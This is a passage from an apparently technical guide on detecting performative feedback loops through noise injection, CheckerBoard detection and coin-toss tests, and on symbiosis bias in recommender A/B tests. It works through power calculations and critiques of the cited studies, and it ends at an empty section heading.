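A developer who suspects a feedback loop can change some of the component's outputs at random and check whether later data change with them. Random changes do not depend on the season, the economy or the individual case, so if later data change with them, the outputs must have affected the environment. These tests differ in how much they alter the outputs and in whether they then measure the component's next prediction, the mix of cases that arrive, or the outcomes.

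### Why a correlation proves nothing

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes how a feedback loop can start without the model owner's knowledge. A classifier scores how likely each search query is to have commercial intent, and one of its inputs is the expected price of an ad click on that query. The team that built it wants the scores only for analysis, but the ad-serving team then starts to consider more ads for queries with high scores. More ads compete for these queries, which raises the price of a click and therefore the next score.

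Queries with high scores this week would tend to have high scores next week even if no one used the scores, so this pattern is not enough to detect feedback. Suppose each query has a lasting level of commercial interest, which varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.4, and its score also fluctuates from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.3. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and a regression of next week's scores on this week's gives a slope of 0.4²/0.5² = 0.64 without any feedback. If feedback added 0.1, the slope would be 0.74, but an evaluator could not tell from the two sets of scores how much of it came from feedback.

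The slope is below 1 because of mean reversion. A very high score is partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. Trends and seasons also affect the relationship. For example, scores for toy queries may rise every December whatever the ad team does. A developer who knew every use of the scores could switch each one off in a small experiment. But Wager and colleagues argue that no one can expect to know every use in large systems where many classifiers feed into each other.

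### Adding noise to the outputs

To detect feedback, the developer adds a small random number ν to each prediction ŷ₁, publishes ŷ₁ + ν and records ν. In the next period the model makes its prediction ŷ₂ as usual. Because ν comes from a random number generator, it is independent of trends, seasons and mean reversion, and it can affect ŷ₂ only if something in the environment reacted to the published number. Everyone who uses the predictions must receive the noisy version, because the test will miss any loop that runs through a team still reading the original predictions.

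Suppose that raising the published prediction by one unit raises the next prediction by β. Then

ŷ₂[ŷ₁ + ν] = ŷ₂[∅] + β(ŷ₁ + ν) = (ŷ₂[∅] + βŷ₁) + βν,

where the square brackets again show what the system has published. The term in round brackets is what the next prediction would have been without the noise. It is independent of ν, so the covariance of ŷ₂ with ν is β times the variance of ν. Dividing by that variance gives the estimator

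β̂ = Cov(ŷ₂, ν)/Var(ν),

which is the slope of an ordinary regression of the next predictions on the noise. The developer never needs to know ŷ₂[∅], which no one can observe.

The term in round brackets acts as random error in this regression. If its standard deviation is σ, the noise has standard deviation σ_ν and there are n independent cases, the standard error is approximately

SE(β̂) = σ/(σ_ν√n).

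With σ = 0.5, σ_ν = 0.1 and 100,000 cases, the standard error of the slope is 0.5/(0.1 × 316), or about 0.016. A true slope of 0.1 would be more than six standard errors from zero, while a slope of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Halving σ_ν doubles the standard error, so getting the same precision then takes four times as many cases.

The developer can gain some precision without adding more noise. Part of the variation in ŷ₂ is predictable from ŷ₁, and Wager and colleagues subtract this part before the regression. In the query example, this reduces σ from 0.5 to 0.38 and the standard error from 0.016 to 0.012.

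Noise also makes the published predictions less accurate. If the scores in the example average zero and β is 0.1, the loop adds 0.1² × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the squared error, while noise of 0.1 adds 0.01, four times as much. The test can still be worthwhile, because the developer can stop adding noise once the slope is known, whereas an undetected loop would continue and might grow.

Chamandy and colleagues studied this trade-off by simulating a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 cases, with outcomes that varied around the model with a standard deviation of 1. Each week they estimated the feedback and subtracted it from the next predictions. With noise of 0.1, the early predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones, but the error then fell quickly. Noise of 1.3 made the early predictions poor and brought little benefit later. A level of 0.7 seemed about right. Removing feedback continuously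 may therefore require much more noise than detecting it.

### Non-linear feedback

The ad team might consider extra ads only for queries whose score exceeds a threshold, and a straight line would describe that response badly. Wager and colleagues replace βy with a function f(y), the amount that a published prediction y adds to the next one. They then subtract the average next prediction among cases with the same ŷ₁:

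ŷ₂ − E[ŷ₂ | ŷ₁] = f(ŷ₁ + ν) − E[f(ŷ₁ + ν) | ŷ₁] + error.

The subtraction removes the average trend for cases with that prediction. The developer can then estimate f by least squares, as a smooth curve with a jump wherever there is reason to expect one. Only cases near the threshold help measure the jump, because noise of 0.1 almost never pushes a score across a threshold half a unit away.

The equation can't determine the intercept of f, because adding a constant to f increases both terms on the right by the same amount and the constant cancels. Suppose a search engine put a badge on every result that had a score, and the badges attracted clicks. All the scores might rise, but those with positive noise would rise no more than those with negative noise, so the test wouldn't detect this feedback. Wager and colleagues fix the intercept by setting the average feedback to zero, a choice they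 call rather arbitrary. The method therefore measures how feedback differs between published predictions, although they define feedback by comparing publishing a prediction with never publishing any.

The method also assumes that feedback is additive, meaning the boost depends only on the published prediction and not on what the next prediction would have been without it. This assumption fails if, for example, extra ads raise click prices more for queries that were about to become expensive anyway. Chamandy and colleagues also assume that only the latest prediction matters, which rules out responses that build up over several periods.

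### The search-engine pilot

Wager and colleagues tested the method on a classifier in use in a search engine. Engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this could create harmful feedback loops. The researchers took about 100,000 records from historical logs, used half to fit the model, and added artificial feedback to the other half. The pilot therefore did not look for a natural loop in the live system.

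The researchers created this feedback with about half a dozen rules. Each rule increased a feature by a random amount in the next period if that feature was already high and the published prediction was above zero on the log-odds scale. They simulated five periods with noise of 0.1. The estimated curve had roughly the same shape as the best additive approximation to the true feedback, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that broke the additivity assumption.

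This is good evidence that the estimator can recover a feedback loop of realistic size from realistic data. But the researchers wrote the rules, and they set the method in advance to look for a jump at zero. The pilot also couldn't test the practical difficulties of a live experiment, such as ensuring that no other team reads the original predictions.

### CheckerBoard detection

A loop can also change which cases arrive, and comparing successive predictions for the same item is a poor way to detect this. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test for such loops called CheckerBoard detection. Take an invented photo site that labels pictures as cats or dogs, where people whose pictures get the right label upload more pictures like them. With the researchers' default settings, the test would work as follows:

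1. The site divides pictures into regions by one feature, such as brightness. For 1,000 pictures it labels every dark picture "cat" and every bright picture "dog", whatever they contain.
2. It swaps the labels for the next 1,000 pictures, then swaps them back, and continues until it has completed 100 such trials.
3. For each trial it compares the first 100 pictures with the last 100 and calculates how the density of correctly labelled pictures changed. It does the same for wrongly labelled pictures.
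4. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks, checks whether the two kinds of change differ over all the trials. The site runs this test separately for each label.

If there is a loop, dark cats and bright dogs become more common during the first trial, and dark dogs and bright cats become more common during the second. A background trend, such as the growing popularity of night-time cat photographs, would continue in the same direction after the swap.

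Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Each case came from one of 200 clusters, and a cluster became more likely to produce further cases whenever the prediction for one of its cases matched a target. Detection depended heavily on the size of this increase. In one set of runs, only one class responded to predictions. The method detected the loop in 94% of these runs when each match added 0.01 to a cluster's weight, 72% when it added 0.001, and 10% when it added 0.0001. The method also reported a loop in 10% of runs that had none, so it could not distinguish the weakest loop from no loop.

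The researchers also added background drift. In one test, all the clusters jumped to random new positions several times during a run. False detections stayed rare, and real loops remained detectable unless the jumps came more often than the label swaps. In another test, the clusters moved gradually, which had little effect on the results. They warn that gradual drift can still mislead the method if a cluster crosses from one region into another within a trial. Longer trials give a loop more time to develop, but they also make such a crossing more likely.

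When there was no feedback, the method still reported a loop in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this rate low, but their significance threshold was 1%. At that threshold, ten or more false detections in 50 runs would almost never happen by chance, even allowing for a separate test on each class. This may be because both sets of changes come from the same trials, whereas the Mann-Whitney test assumes independent samples. Developers should therefore not assume that a CheckerBoard result with p < 0.01 has a 1% false-alarm rate.

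A better-calibrated test would need to account for the small number of swaps. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) analyses experiments that switch a system between treatments over time, and notes that they can produce many observations but few independent assignments. A CheckerBoard run has 100,000 cases but only 100 trials, and the labels alternate on a fixed schedule instead of a random one. For randomised schedules, the paper compares the observed result with the results that other possible schedules would have given, using only outcomes that are known under the hypothesis of no effect. This controls the false-positive rate if no one anticipates the switches and the experimenter knows how long each treatment's effects last.

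CheckerBoard detection also works less well alongside a live model. The detection rate for one loop fell from 100% to 58% when a threshold classifier that influenced the stream handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. The classifier had driven the stream towards a stable state, in which the loop still exists but no longer changes the data. With a narrower checkerboard pattern, the detection rate returned to 100% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases, but reached only 12% when it handled half.

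ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector that checks for changes in the data, detected most of the simulated loops when paired with the threshold classifier, but it can't distinguish a loop from background drift. DDM, an ordinary drift detector that checks for rising error, detected none of the loops because they could make predictions more accurate.

The method did well on two real datasets, one on water quality and one on loans, with artificial feedback. It failed at every strength of feedback on a dataset of credit card transactions, of which only 0.172% were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues had not yet tried it on a live system.

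### Assigning predictions by coin toss

Outcome performativity, where a prediction about an individual changes that individual's outcome, allows a simpler test. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) calls this test outcome performativity A/B detection (OPAB). For each case, a coin toss determines whether the published prediction is 0 or 1. People act on the prediction, the evaluator records the outcome, and a chi-squared test compares the outcome rates of cases given a 0 and cases given a 1.

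Randomisation is necessary because ordinary predictions depend on the case. Suppose loan officers predict that some applicants will default, and 20% of those applicants do, compared with 10% of the others. The officers may have caused some defaults by charging those applicants higher interest, or they may have recognised the riskier applicants. If the predictions are random, the two groups contain similar applicants on average, so a difference in default rates too large to attribute to chance shows that the predictions affected the outcomes.

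An evaluator can run this test while collecting training data, before any model exists. But the test works only if people respond to the random predictions as they would to real ones. If loan officers know the scores come from a coin toss, they will probably ignore them, and the test will find no effect.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose each group has N cases, the true outcome rates are α₀ and α₁, and their average is p. If the predictions have no effect, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/N). The chi-squared statistic is the squared difference divided by the square of this standard error:

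χ² = N(α₀ − α₁)²/(2p(1 − p)).

A result is significant at the 5% level if χ² exceeds 3.841. Gower-Winter and Krempl set the statistic to this critical value and solve for the sample size, which gives

N = 3.841 × 2p(1 − p)/(α₀ − α₁)².

For outcome rates of 10% and 20%, p is 0.15 and N is about 98 per group. For rates of 10% and 12%, N is about 1,880.

Gower-Winter and Krempl describe N as the minimum sample size for reliable detection, but a test with N cases per group detects the effect only about half the time. At that size, the expected difference equals the threshold for significance, so the observed difference is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. To detect the effect 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96, which requires about twice as many cases ((2.80/1.96)² ≈ 2.04).

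| Outcome rates | Formula (about 50% power) | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 98 | 200 | 268 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 | 5,140 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,220 | 14,750 | 19,750 |

The numbers are cases per group, so the whole test needs twice as many.

Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of outcome rates that a test of a given size can't tell apart the "region of indistinguishability". With 1,000 cases per group and a base rate of 10%, their formula gives a region that extends to an increase of about 2.8 percentage points. The increase must be about 4 points for the test to detect it with 80% power. An evaluator who finds no effect should report the limit of what the test could detect, because the test may have been too small to detect feedback.

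The same reasoning applies to noise injection. To detect a slope β with 80% power, the standard error must be at most β/2.8, so the test needs

n = (2.8σ/(σ_ν β))².

With σ = 0.5 and σ_ν = 0.1, a slope of 0.05 requires about 78,000 cases and a slope of 0.01 almost two million.

### The Open Bandit case study

Gower-Winter and Krempl also applied OPAB to real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop that displayed recommended items in three positions on the page. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues had published the data in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020). During a week in November 2019, the shop chose some of these recommendations at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated the left and right positions as the two "predictions", discarded the centre position, and used clicks as outcomes.

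Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men's items was tiny, with a correlation of 0.004 between position and clicks, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 percentage points at a click rate of 0.5%. With two datasets tested, a p-value of 0.014 is only moderate evidence that the effect is real.

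The researchers then drew 1,000 random subsamples of each size from the men's data. They detected the effect in 9.4% of samples with N = 10,000 and in 52.3% with N = 100,000. These rates are a useful check on the formula. If the three positions had equal shares of the data, the p-value implies that the formula would require about 96,000 cases per group. The test succeeded about half the time close to that number.

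In the women's data, at most 4.2% of samples gave a significant result. Gower-Winter and Krempl interpret this as a low false-positive rate, but all the samples came from one dataset in which the two positions had almost the same click rate. Large samples from it overlap heavily and mostly repeat the overall result, so they don't show how often new data would give a false positive.

Detection improved when the researchers discarded most of the non-clicks so that half of the records were clicks. For men's items, the detection rate at N = 1,000 rose from 5% to 23.4%. Discarding non-clicks reduces the number of records analysed, but not the number of shoppers who must see random placements. Gower-Winter and Krempl give the original click rate as about 0.05%, but Saito and colleagues report 0.51% for the randomly chosen men's items. Even at the higher rate, collecting the 500 clicks needed for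 a balanced sample of 1,000 takes nearly 100,000 displays.

The case study shows that OPAB can detect small effects in real data. It provides little evidence about predictions, because a position on a page isn't a forecast of whether someone will click. It also doesn't show a complete feedback loop, which would require the shop to use the clicks in later recommendations.

### What each test can miss

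| | Noise injection | CheckerBoard | OPAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the outputs | A small random error in each | Fixed labels for whole regions, swapped regularly | A coin toss for each case |
| Effect it looks for | A change in the next prediction for the same item | A change in which cases arrive | A change in the individual's outcome |
| Cost to users | Slightly worse outputs | About half the labels are wrong | About half the predictions are wrong |
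| Tests so far | Artificial feedback in simulations and real logs | Artificial feedback in simulated and real data | Artificial feedback, and real clicks by position |

At the fashion shop, random recommendations got about a quarter fewer clicks than those chosen by an algorithm that learned from earlier clicks. Shoppers clicked on men's items in 0.67% of displays when the algorithm chose them and 0.51% when the shop chose them at random. For women's items the rates were 0.64% and 0.48%. A shop can accept that loss for a week, but random predictions about who needs intensive care would be indefensible, and even withholding a useful prediction from some patients raises ethical questions. Noise injection is the easiest method to justify in such settings, although a small error in a risk score still matters if it moves a patient across a treatment threshold.

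All the tests can miss slow loops. OPAB requires observed outcomes, which in lending can take years. CheckerBoard detection requires a noticeable change within one trial. Noise injection usually measures effects only one period ahead, and drawing fresh noise every day also hides responses to long-term averages. Suppose users react to the average prediction over the last 30 days, and a one-unit rise in that average raises the next prediction by 0.1. Each unit of one day's noise changes the next prediction by only 0.1/30, or about 0.003, far below the standard error of 0.016 in the earlier example. If the developer draws the noise once for each item and keeps it for 30 days, the slope is the full 0.1.

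Loops that act through the whole population are harder to detect, because independent noise averages out. Across 100,000 items, noise of 0.1 changes the average prediction by only about 0.0003. Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, analyse this problem for ride-hailing companies studying how pay affects the number of drivers. A company can raise pay slightly for a random half of its drivers and lower it for the rest, which measures how one driver responds while the market stays the same. If all drivers got a rise, more of them would work and each would get fewer passengers, so the total response would be smaller than the experiment suggests. A traffic forecast has the same problem when noise sends a few drivers to another road without changing the congestion there.

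Wager and Xu correct for this with a model of the market in which drivers affect each other only through a few totals, such as the number of drivers available. They use the model to calculate how these totals would change if everyone's pay changed. The correction may be inaccurate if drivers also affect each other in other ways.

The alternative is a switchback experiment, which changes the outputs for everyone at once and alternates between versions over time. This includes the population-wide response, but effects of one version can carry over into the next period. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) study systems in which the influence of the past decays exponentially. With standard designs, halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long, compared with four times if there were no carryover. Discarding the data just after each switch brings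 this close to four times. A feedback loop that takes months to settle would still require very long periods between switches.

Effects can also cancel across groups. Suppose that a prediction of default raises the default rate from 10% to 15% among applicants who then pay more interest, but lowers it from 10% to 5% among applicants who respond by saving. If the groups are of equal size, the overall default rate is 10% with either prediction, and OPAB can't detect the effects however large the sample. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can therefore show that predictions affect outcomes but can't rule this out. Noise injection has the same weakness if the slope is positive for some items and negative for others.

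An evaluator who suspects such a difference can test each group separately. For 80% power, this takes about 690 cases per prediction among the applicants who pay more interest and 440 among those who save. The evaluator must identify the groups from information recorded before the coin toss, because selecting people by how they responded would undo the randomisation.

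## A/B tests when both versions share training data

Adding noise to a model's outputs can reveal whether they affect the environment, but a developer choosing between models A and B usually runs an A/B test. The developer randomly assigns each user to one of the models and compares the two groups' average outcomes, such as clicks or purchases. The developer wants to know how the average outcome would differ if everyone used B instead of A. This difference is called the global or total treatment effect, and the developer has to estimate it while some users are on each model.

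The estimate is sound under the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which requires that one user's assignment not affect another user's outcome and that there be no hidden treatments. The second condition means that B must be the same treatment for everyone who receives it, and the same in the test as after launch.

Many recommenders retrain during an A/B test on the clicks of all users, so what version B recommends today depends on what users of version A clicked yesterday. Because B has learned partly from A's data, it also differs from the B that the company would launch. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In their view, a test should include the feedback from an algorithm's outputs to its own later training, because that feedback will still exist after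 launch, but suppress the feedback between the two algorithms, which exists only because of the test.

### A test that picks the wrong winner

In an invented example, recommendation algorithm A explores, meaning that it recommends items it knows little about in order to learn from the response, and algorithm B never does. Exploring lowers A's value by 1 point per user. Either algorithm's value per user rises by 4 points multiplied by the fraction of its training data that comes from exploration.

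If everyone gets A, all the training data comes from exploration and A scores 4 − 1 = 3. If everyone gets B, none does and B scores 0. In a half-and-half test with pooled data, half of each algorithm's training data comes from exploration, so A scores 2 − 1 = 1 and B scores 2. B scores 1 point higher in the test, although launching it for everyone would be 3 points worse than launching A.

Recruiting more users would only make this wrong answer more precise. Changing the share of users on each version doesn't help either. If a share p of users is on A, then A scores 4p − 1 and B scores 4p, so B leads by 1 point at every split.

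### When pooled tests still pick the better algorithm

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies when pooling training data reverses the result of an A/B test. It models each recommender as a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns from the results. The algorithm's regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

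A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, so it can get stuck on a worse option. In one set of simulations, one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. After one try of each, there is a 4% chance that the better option has failed and the worse one has succeeded. The better option's average is then 0, and the worse one's always stays above 0, so a greedy algorithm running alone never tries the better option again. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users, T. With the right amount of exploration, regret grows only in proportion to log T.

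In a pooled test, the exploring algorithm keeps trying both options, and the greedy algorithm uses the resulting data to correct its mistake. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a constant however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's regret grows at least logarithmically with the length of the test. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, even though it performs far worse when run alone.

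Pooling the training data does not reverse the ranking of the two algorithms if the worse one explores too much, because it keeps wasting recommendations whatever data it receives. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard families of exploring algorithms. The ranking also held in simulations where the worse algorithm started with wrong beliefs about the options, although a single pooled test then identified the better algorithm less reliably than separate runs did.

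In this model, a win for the algorithm that explores more is believable. A win for the one that explores less is ambiguous, since its rival may be exploring too much or may be supplying it with data. For companies that move users to a new version in stages, the paper proposes checking whether the average outcome over all users falls as more of them move to the apparent winner. If it does, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm. In the invented example, B leads by 1 point both times, but the average over all users is three times A's share of users, so it falls from 1.5 to 0.75 when that share drops from a half to a quarter.

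The check can miss a reversal because, in the bandit model, a few exploring users may supply enough data for everyone, so the decline may appear only close to full rollout. A seasonal drop between stages can also trigger a false warning. The proofs assume that all users respond to an option in the same way on average and that these responses never change, so the proofs don't account for personal taste or any effect of recommendations on users.

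### Pooled data can also do harm

In the examples so far, pooled data gave an algorithm an undeserved advantage. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which a simple model is trained on the choices of a model that has more information about users.

Suppose half of a site's visitors are football fans. Fans click on a football video 30% of the time and other visitors 2%, while everyone clicks on a news video 20% of the time. Only algorithm B can tell who is a fan. Algorithm A's best choice is to show everyone news, which gets 20% compared with 16% for football. But B shows football only to fans, so football's click rate in the pooled log is 30%, and A switches to football for everyone and drops to 16%. A doesn't switch back, because with half the visitors on each algorithm, the pooled rate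 for football is now 20.7%, still above the 20% for news. B gets 25%, so its measured lead is 9 points instead of the true 5.

In a simulation by Merkov and colleagues, the simpler model's click rate likewise stayed low throughout the test. Training each model on its own log solved the problem but left each with less data.

### Separate training data

A data-diverted test trains each algorithm only on data from its own users. This cuts the training loop between the two, although they still share the same items and the same creators. In the exploration example it gives the correct scores of 3 and 0, provided that only the mix of data matters. But each algorithm also has half as much data as it would have after launch. Brennan and colleagues take account of the amount with a model in which the outcome for user i is

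Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ)M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Here zᵢ is user i's algorithm, β is its direct effect, M is the number of items and δ is the value of each extra item. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how much user j's data inform the recommendations for user i, and γ measures how useful data from user j's algorithm are to user i's. In the example, β is −1 for A and 0 for B, γ is 4 if user j is on A and 0 otherwise, δ is 0, and each user's weights add up to 1.

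| Test | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one algorithm | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Half and half, pooled data | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Half and half, separate data | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% of users on each, separate data | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Half and half by cluster, a quarter of the weight between clusters | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

With half the data, A gains only 2 from exploration, so the test picks the right winner but measures only a third of the true difference. With a tenth of the data, A gains 0.4, and the test picks the wrong winner again. The common precaution of making the arms equal in size and leaving the other users out of the analysis doesn't help here, because B performs just as well with less data.

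Keeping the two arms' training data separate also requires additional infrastructure. Li and colleagues point out that a platform ranking posts by predicted likes would have to count likes separately for each arm and store two fine-tuned neural networks for each of the many tests it runs in parallel.

The usual significance test also fails. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, simulated a video platform with 1.28 million users and compared an algorithm with itself 100 times. When the two copies trained on separate data, the difference in the proportion of short videos was significant at the 5% level in 94% of tests, and the difference in viewing time in 65%. Copies trained on different data become different by chance, and this affects every user in an arm at once, so adding users doesn't average it out. A developer can measure this variation by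 running such A/A tests before the comparison.

### Separate users and items

Some effects are on the items themselves, such as whether new videos attract viewers. An ordinary A/B test can't measure these effects because both arms share one catalogue, so a video that A's users discover also becomes popular with B's users. A user-corpus co-diverted test therefore divides the items as well as the users, and each group of users sees only its own portion of the items.

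*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) gives 5% of users 5% of the catalogue, so that each item has about as many potential viewers as it would after a full launch. It counts how many items reach a given number of positive interactions within 7 days to measure short-term growth, and within 3 months to measure long-term growth.

*Online Matching* (2023) reports a large test of this kind, which divided around ten million recently uploaded videos into ten slices. Each experiment assigned one slice to 6% of user traffic and reduced overall engagement by only 0.05%. Because 6% of the traffic was assigned to 10% of the videos, each video had about 60% of the audience it would have at full scale.

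Restricting the catalogue adds another error if one algorithm depends more than the other on having many items to choose from. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, halving the catalogue lowers each algorithm's score by δM/2, and these reductions cancel in the comparison only if δ is the same for both algorithms.

### Randomising by cluster

If the algorithms learn about each user mostly from similar users, the developer can group similar users and assign whole groups to A or B. Both algorithms keep the full catalogue and all the data, and only learning across groups causes bias. In the table, a quarter of the weight crosses between groups, and the measured difference is two thirds of the true one.

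Randomizing by cluster makes the results less precise. Brennan and colleagues estimate that the standard error grows by a factor of about √(N/C) for N users in C clusters, which is 100 for a million users in 100 countries. This is close to the worst case, but even if the outcomes of two users in the same country have a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 10, equivalent to losing 99% of the users.

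Their field evidence comes from a 25% test, randomised by country, on a recommender with millions of users. The treatment promoted recently published content. During the test, users in control countries watched more of the new content if users in their country had previously engaged with the same content as users in treated countries. This would be expected if the shared model had learned from the treated countries' data which new items were good. Among the treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference.

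The pattern is good evidence that the arms influenced each other, but it doesn't measure how wrong the test's result was. Nobody randomised how much countries overlap, and countries that share a language with a treated one may have become more interested in new content for other reasons. The flat line among treated countries makes that explanation less likely. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis isn't fully rigorous.

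### Weighting and filtering the shared data

Discarding all of the other arm's data is wasteful when the two algorithms mostly recommend the same things. Si's weighted training keeps every record but changes how much it counts. A classifier estimates e(x), the probability that a record with features x came from the treatment arm. If a share p of users is in treatment, the record gets these weights:

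treatment model: e(x)/p
control model: (1 − e(x))/(1 − p)

In a half-and-half test where 60% of long-video records come from treatment, each such record counts 1.2 times for the treatment model and 0.8 times for the control model. If the classifier is accurate, each model trains on the mix of data its own arm produces. The method resembles the reweighting in off-policy estimation, except that the weights correct the training instead of the score. Si proves that these weights have the lowest mean square, his measure of wasted data, of any weights that restore the right mix.

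His simulated platform ranked videos by viewing time plus either 10 or 9 times the predicted chance that the user finishes the video. The table gives the errors in the estimated effect on viewing time over 100 tests.

| Training method | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −0.059 | 0.009 |
| Frozen during the test | −0.047 | 0.008 |
| Separate | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| Weighted | −0.005 | 0.012 |

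Weighting was the most accurate overall, but it still gave false positives in 45% of A/A tests on the proportion of short videos. It also requires training two models and a classifier, and it can't recover data that an arm would never have produced. In the exploration example, all the exploratory records come from A, so they get a weight of 0 for B, and the result is the same as with separate data.

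*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) filters records instead of weighting them. It addresses automated ad auctions, where a company's model picks an ad and bids for the space. A record exists only if the bid wins, so the training data depend on both choices. The filter keeps a record from the other model only if the model being trained would have ranked the ad nearly as high and bid nearly as much. In simulation, the distance from a model trained without interference was 6.61 with pooled data, 0.80 with separate data, and 0.51 with a strict filter that kept about 22% of the other model's records.

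The researchers also ran a live test with a reference model that had served all the traffic for two days and trained only on its own data. The cost per click in local currency was 19.58 for the reference, 9.73 for the pooled model, 10.74 for the separately trained model, 20.02 with a filter on bids alone and 24.94 with a looser filter on both choices. The aim was to match the reference, so lower costs also count as errors. But the comparison covered one advertiser for three days, and the reference's 95% interval, 13.33 to 32.16, overlaps all the other intervals. The reference had also trained on earlier days than the other models. The researchers work for the advertising company. Their result is weak evidence for the filter, but a company could use the procedure to measure symbiosis bias directly if it can temporarily give one model all the traffic.

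### How the designs compare in simulation

Brennan and colleagues tested pooled, data-diverted, co-diverted and clustered designs on 100 simulated users and 1,000 items, with ten new items in each of 100 periods. After ten periods of random recommendations, each test compared two of four algorithms. One recommended items at random, one used users' true tastes, one recommended items like those a user had already chosen, and one recommended items that similar users had chosen. The tests measured the take-up rate, which is how often users chose to interact with items. The researchers found each algorithm's true rate by running it in both arms.

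Pooled tests were biased in most comparisons, and in the worst cases they overstated an algorithm's take-up rate nearly tenfold. The bias was often one-sided, with one algorithm benefiting much more than the other from data sharing. When users had clearly distinct tastes, all three alternatives reduced the error in the estimated treatment effect, co-diversion the most and clustering the least.

That order does not always hold. In one comparison between the two algorithms that learn from past choices, co-diversion gave the most biased take-up rate for one of them when tastes were most distinct. Clustering produced wider error bars, but it did not introduce the opposite error that comes from having too little data or too few items. The simulation had only 100 users, so halving the data was a severe loss. A platform with millions of users might lose less by separating the data than this simulation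 suggests.

### Switching the whole system over time

A switchback experiment alternates all users between algorithms A and B, so only one runs at a time, with the whole catalogue and all the traffic. However, when the algorithms retrain, training data carry over from one period to the next, along with users' habits.

Suppose the recommenders in the exploration example train on the last 28 days of data and the company switches between A and B every week. Any 28-day window then contains 14 days of data from each algorithm, so A scores 1 and B scores 2, as in the pooled test. If the company switches every eight weeks instead, the previous algorithm's data take four weeks to leave the training window. Averaged over whole periods, A scores 2 and B scores 1, which is the right order but a third of the true difference. The company gets the true scores of 3 and 0 only if it also discards the first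 four weeks of each period.

Four such periods take 32 weeks, during which seasons and fashions change. Li and colleagues give the example of umbrellas, which sell better in the rainy season regardless of the algorithm. The company could shorten the periods by training each algorithm only on data from its own periods, but this would not undo changes in the users, who may see a product under A and buy it under B. Brennan and colleagues add that switchbacks expose a lot of traffic to an unproven version, which makes them unattractive to a platform like the one in their field test.

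### Long-running holdout groups

After launching a new version, a company can keep a small random group of users on the old one for months. Comparing this holdout group with everyone else can reveal slow changes in users, such as boredom or new habits, that a two-week test is too short to detect.

Running the comparison longer doesn't remove symbiosis bias. If the company launches A for 95% of users, keeps 5% on B and pools the data, A scores 2.8 and B scores 3.8, and B will still appear better after a year. Training B only on the holdout group's data leaves it with a twentieth of the data. Freezing B avoids that shortage but makes B more outdated each month, so the comparison also includes the benefit of retraining. In either case, the holdout users still see a catalogue that creators have adapted to A.

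### The test's own duration and scale

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, write the remaining error as

Bias(ρ) = τ(ρ) − τ*.

τ(ρ) is the difference a test measures when a share ρ of users has the new version, and τ* is the difference between full deployments of the two versions after the environment has settled. In performative prediction terms, τ* compares each version on the data its own deployment produces, whereas the test compares both on data produced by a mixture of the two.

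Zheng and Zhao work at the games platform Roblox, where a small test group may have too few players online at once for a multiplayer game. They report that a new thumbnail format launched in two phases, with no significant effect in tests before each phase but a positive effect after each. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails once the format was live. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than before. The paper gives no figures and doesn't explain how it separated the later gains from background shift, so these cases suggest that scale matters but don't establish how much.

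They argue that small tests usually favour the existing version because the environment has adapted to it. This is plausible for changes that need creators or other players to respond, but it is wrong for a new algorithm that benefits from the old one's exploration, as B does in the example.

Even when each version trains only on its own data, an A/B test can miss effects that appear only at a larger scale. Suppose creators start making videos for a new recommender only once it reaches 30% of their audience. A two-week test on 5% of users, with perfectly separate data, would correctly measure how those users respond during the test but miss the creators' response. A later stage with half of all users could reveal it, but only if it runs long enough for creators to make new videos.

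## Inferring feedback from records and outside audits

Adding noise to a component's outputs or running an A/B test requires control of the component. An evaluator who arrives later may have only the records, and a regulator or academic may have only what a platform displays to its visitors. They can still learn about feedback, but without randomisation they have to rely more on assumptions.

### What the records can't separate

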